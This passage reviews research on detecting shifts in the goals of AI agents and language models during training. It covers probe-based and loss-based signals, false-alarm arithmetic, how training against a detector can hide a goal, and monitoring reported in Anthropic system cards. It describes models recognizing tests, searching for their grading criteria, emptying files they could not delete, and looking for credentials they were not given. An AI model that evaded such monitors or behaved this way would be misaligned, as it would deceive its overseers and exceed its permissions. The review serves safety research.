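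Researchers can follow this kind of information through training. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a model on recorded behaviour in a gridworld and fitted linear probes at different layers and training steps. The data did not label subgoals, but the probes could still read them from the model's activations, and accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% around the middle layers. However, these were the subgoals of the agents whose behaviour the model had learned to predict. A model can represent a goal because it is predicting someone else's actions, as a language model does when it predicts what a villain in a story will do, so finding that a goal has become readable does not show that the model has begun to pursue it.

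### Signals that respond to other changes

At the other extreme are signals that do not require researchers to name a goal at all. *Grounding Insight* (2026) derives one from the temporal-difference error, which measures how far an agent's estimate of future reward was off after one more step:

error = r + γV(next position) − V(current position)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount rate and V is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. If the agent values its current position at 6, receives no reward, and moves to a position it values at 8, then with γ = 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2, which means the agent is doing better than it expected.

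*Grounding Insight* reports that its signal flags internal reorganization before the agent's behaviour changes. The signal also continues after the agent has settled on the best path, because the agent's estimates are still improving. In goal monitoring, this would cause false alarms. The signal could also miss a real change of goal. In CoinRun's training levels, an agent that switched from seeking the coin to seeking the end of the level would still collect the reward it expected, so the reward would not make the error rise.

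Gains in ability can also be mistaken for changes in goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may keep failing because it lacks ability rather than the goal. In that study, a language model moved through grids towards a goal square, and researchers used probes to reconstruct its internal map of each grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been the best moves on the reconstructed map. Further training that corrected the map would change the model's activations and its path without changing its goal.

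Nghiem and colleagues had the same difficulty with language models. Two of their Llama runs moved almost equally far along the main direction in which fine-tuning changes activations, but the run trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the run trained on subtle misinformation gave them 29.2% of the time. Only the full set of seven traits separated the two runs. The monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints with these alignment traits, and 36.9% when they were replaced with seven others, such as humour and formality.

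An LLC for each layer would fall between these approaches. Elliott and colleagues suggest that estimating refined LLCs for individual layers might reveal structure that the policy alone does not show, though they have not tested this in agents. If the later layers changed and the early ones did not, researchers might suspect a change in how the agent chooses actions rather than in how it perceives its environment. But like the LLC of the whole network, these estimates would not show which corner an agent was heading for.

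| Signal | What researchers choose first | What a change could indicate | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference error | Nothing beyond the reward | The agent is revising its reward estimates | Whether its goal changed at all |
| Probe for an object | The object | Its position became easier or harder to read | Whether the agent seeks the object, avoids it or merely tracks it |
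| Persona direction | The trait | Activations moved towards that trait | Any goal outside the chosen traits |
| LLC of each layer | How to divide the network | Which layers became simpler or more complex | What the new computation is for |

Investigators could use a signal to identify a particular goal only if someone had already thought of that goal. Signals without this requirement would still leave them with most of the work of identifying the goal.

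### How many alarms would be real

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real changes are rare. Suppose researchers monitor 1,000 checkpoints, and a shift in goals occurs at five of them. If the detector catches 90% of shifts and goes off at 2% of the other checkpoints, it gives on average 4.5 true alarms (0.9 × 5) and 19.9 false ones (0.02 × 995), so only about 18% of its alarms are real.

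The next table varies the numbers. The second row uses the seven-trait monitor's detection rate, and the last row uses the share of dangerous checkpoints in that monitor's main test.

| Real shifts per 1,000 checkpoints | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 2% | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 2% | 4.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
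| 5 | 90% | 0.2% | 4.5 | 2.0 | 69% |
| 464 | 90% | 2% | 417.6 | 10.7 | 97% |

Catching nearly every real shift barely raises the share of alarms that are real, but cutting false alarms to a tenth makes most alarms real. The last row shows why a detector can look much better in experiments designed to produce misalignment than it would in ordinary training.

The false-alarm rate in ordinary training might be lower than 2%, since none of the false alarms in Nghiem and colleagues' main test came from runs that stayed safe. But there were only 12 such runs, with 156 checkpoints in total. Even if those checkpoints were independent, which they are not, a detector with a 1.9% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of raising no alarm at any of them.

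One could require two alarms in a row. If errors at successive checkpoints were independent and a shift stayed visible for two checkpoints, this would leave about 4.1 true alarms and 0.4 false ones, so 91% of alarms would be true. But a gain in ability that set off a false alarm at one checkpoint would probably still be there at the next and set off another.

At 18%, the detector would be too unreliable to justify stopping a large training run at every warning, but it could still pick out about 24 checkpoints for a thorough behavioural test. That use requires a test that can confirm whether a change occurred, and there may be no such test for goals.

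### Using the signal to steer training

*High-level interpretability* suggests that an overseer could use a reliable objective detector as part of the training signal, rewarding the system for having approved objectives. This is risky because training would then favour anything that satisfies the detector.

Suppose a probe measures an unwanted goal along one direction of the activations, and the goal's representation is (3, 0), where the first coordinate is the probe's direction. Penalizing the probe's output could remove the goal, giving (0, 0). It could also rotate the representation to (0, 3), with later layers learning to use the new direction. The probe's output is zero in both cases, but in the second the agent still has the goal. If the goal helps the agent earn reward, the second solution may be easier to reach through training.

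Discarding runs that set off an alarm is a weaker kind of pressure. Suppose 10 out of 100 runs acquire a bad goal, and an alarm catches 90% of those runs and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Roughly 89 runs remain, one of which has the bad goal, so the share of bad runs falls from 10% to about 1%. The alarm has already missed the remaining bad run, so checking it again would not help. Repeatedly adjusting the training set-up until the alarm stops is worse, because developers may settle on a set-up that hides the problem.

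Anthropic tried to limit this risk when training Claude Mythos Preview. According to the system card published with the model (2026), developers sometimes fixed training problems that internal monitoring had revealed, but never used the monitored activations as a direct training signal. This leaves some indirect pressure, since developers are more likely to fix problems that the monitor can detect.

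LLC-based measures could face the same difficulty. Elliott and colleagues describe patterning, a technique that measures how the geometry of the loss responds to the training data and uses those measurements to steer a model towards desired behaviour. A developer who steered a model this way would need a separate signal, kept out of training, to check the result.

### Validating a signal with a planted goal switch

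A researcher can deliberately change an agent's goal and test whether a signal detects the change. Brown and Young's two-stage training provides much of what this experiment needs, including a known switching step and a behavioural test of preferences. Eight of the 96 two-stage agents in their first set of experiments trained on the same goal in both stages and could serve as controls.

To validate an internal signal, the experiment could go as follows:

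1. Put both objects in every maze throughout training, and reward the agent for reaching only one of them. This prevents the signal from responding merely to the appearance of a new object.
2. At a known step, start rewarding the other object in some runs. Leave the reward unchanged in a second group, and give a third group harder mazes with the original reward, so that it gains ability without a new goal.
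3. Fix the alarm threshold beforehand and have someone who does not know which runs were switched compute the signal at each checkpoint.
4. At the same checkpoints, use separate test mazes to measure the probability that the agent goes to each object.
5. Compare the step of the alarm with the step at which the agent's preference changes, and count the alarms in the two groups whose reward stayed the same.

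An agent's goal may not change when the reward switches. The agent may take thousands of steps to prefer the new object, or may keep pursuing the old one as well. A signal that jumps at the switch might only reflect the sudden loss of reward, which the trainers could see anyway. A harder test would compute the signal only on mazes where the two objects are next to each other, so that agents with either goal take nearly the same path.

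The control groups would need to be large. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unchanged runs set off an alarm, researchers would need about 300 such runs with no alarms. Brown and Young trained about that many agents in total, so this is feasible in small mazes, though not for large language models.

No published study seems to have tested an internal signal in this way. Brown and Young planted the goals and measured the resulting preferences, but did not report an internal signal across the switch. Nghiem and colleagues tracked internal signals and compared dangerous fine-tuning with a matched harmless version, but they measured misaligned answers rather than goals.

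Passing such a test would also not show that the signal works for goals unlike the planted ones. When Nghiem and colleagues refitted their monitor without the three sets of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they left out the dangerous extreme-sports data, the only set outside the advice category that had misaligned all four models, it missed 68%. The monitor did not detect the problem reliably when fitted on too few examples of it, and developers have no examples of a goal they don't expect.

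### What Anthropic has tracked during training

Two Anthropic system cards describe attempts to track the internals of much larger models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares snapshots from different points in training, using made-up scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, such as a chance to delete incriminating files without leaving a record. Over training, the model misbehaved less in these scenarios, but internal features related to recognizing a test became more active, including one that responds to fake or suspicious content.

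The improvement could therefore have come from better values or from better recognition of tests. To find out, Anthropic suppressed the test-related features and repeated the scenarios. Misbehaviour increased in some tests and stayed at zero in another, about financial crime. In the main set of scenarios, the rate was still no higher than the previous model's, Claude Sonnet 4, which was roughly 11%. An earlier snapshot was more sensitive to the suppression, and in some cases its rate rose above Claude Sonnet 4's.

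Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests explained part of the improvement and that the model had also become better behaved for other reasons. Behavioural scores alone could not have shown this, so the comparison is the strongest practical argument here for looking at internals during training. However, it does not show that the model's goal changed, because, as Anthropic points out, recognizing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The features were also only slightly better than chance at predicting which individual responses would be misaligned.

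Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview during post-training. It chose sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, and periodically sampled transcripts of the model at work. It flagged a transcript if a feature's strongest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Each feature would flag about one transcript in 100 even if nothing had changed, so a Claude-based system grouped the flagged transcripts and removed cases where, for instance, the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most concerning groups.

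The monitoring found real misbehaviour. A "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. In another case, the model had to delete files, but a bug left it without the tool to do so, and it emptied them instead. A feature associated with guilt activated as it considered this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong might encourage worse behaviour elsewhere. Finding episodes like these, which developers might want to keep out of training, is probably easier than recognizing that the model as a whole has a new goal. Anthropic later used the same kind of monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7.

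Its attempt to explain changes over post-training was less successful. Researchers took transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the pretrained and post-trained models continue them. Cheating on tasks and acting beyond the user's request became more common over post-training, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common. Choosing transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved may have exaggerated the increases.

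Anthropic could not trace these changes to particular internal representations, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training. Seven-trait monitors, persona features and probes all rely on a direction keeping roughly the same meaning from one checkpoint to the next. If a feature promotes an action at one checkpoint and inhibits it at another, its activity alone cannot show whether the model is becoming more dangerous.

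A feature can have opposite effects even within one checkpoint. In one transcript, the model was searching a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. When researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched less, often because it stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, but the model continued the task by ordinary means and did not seem to consider the unsafe approach. An alarm on that feature would go off whether a model had become more inclined to take risks or more inclined to notice and refuse them.
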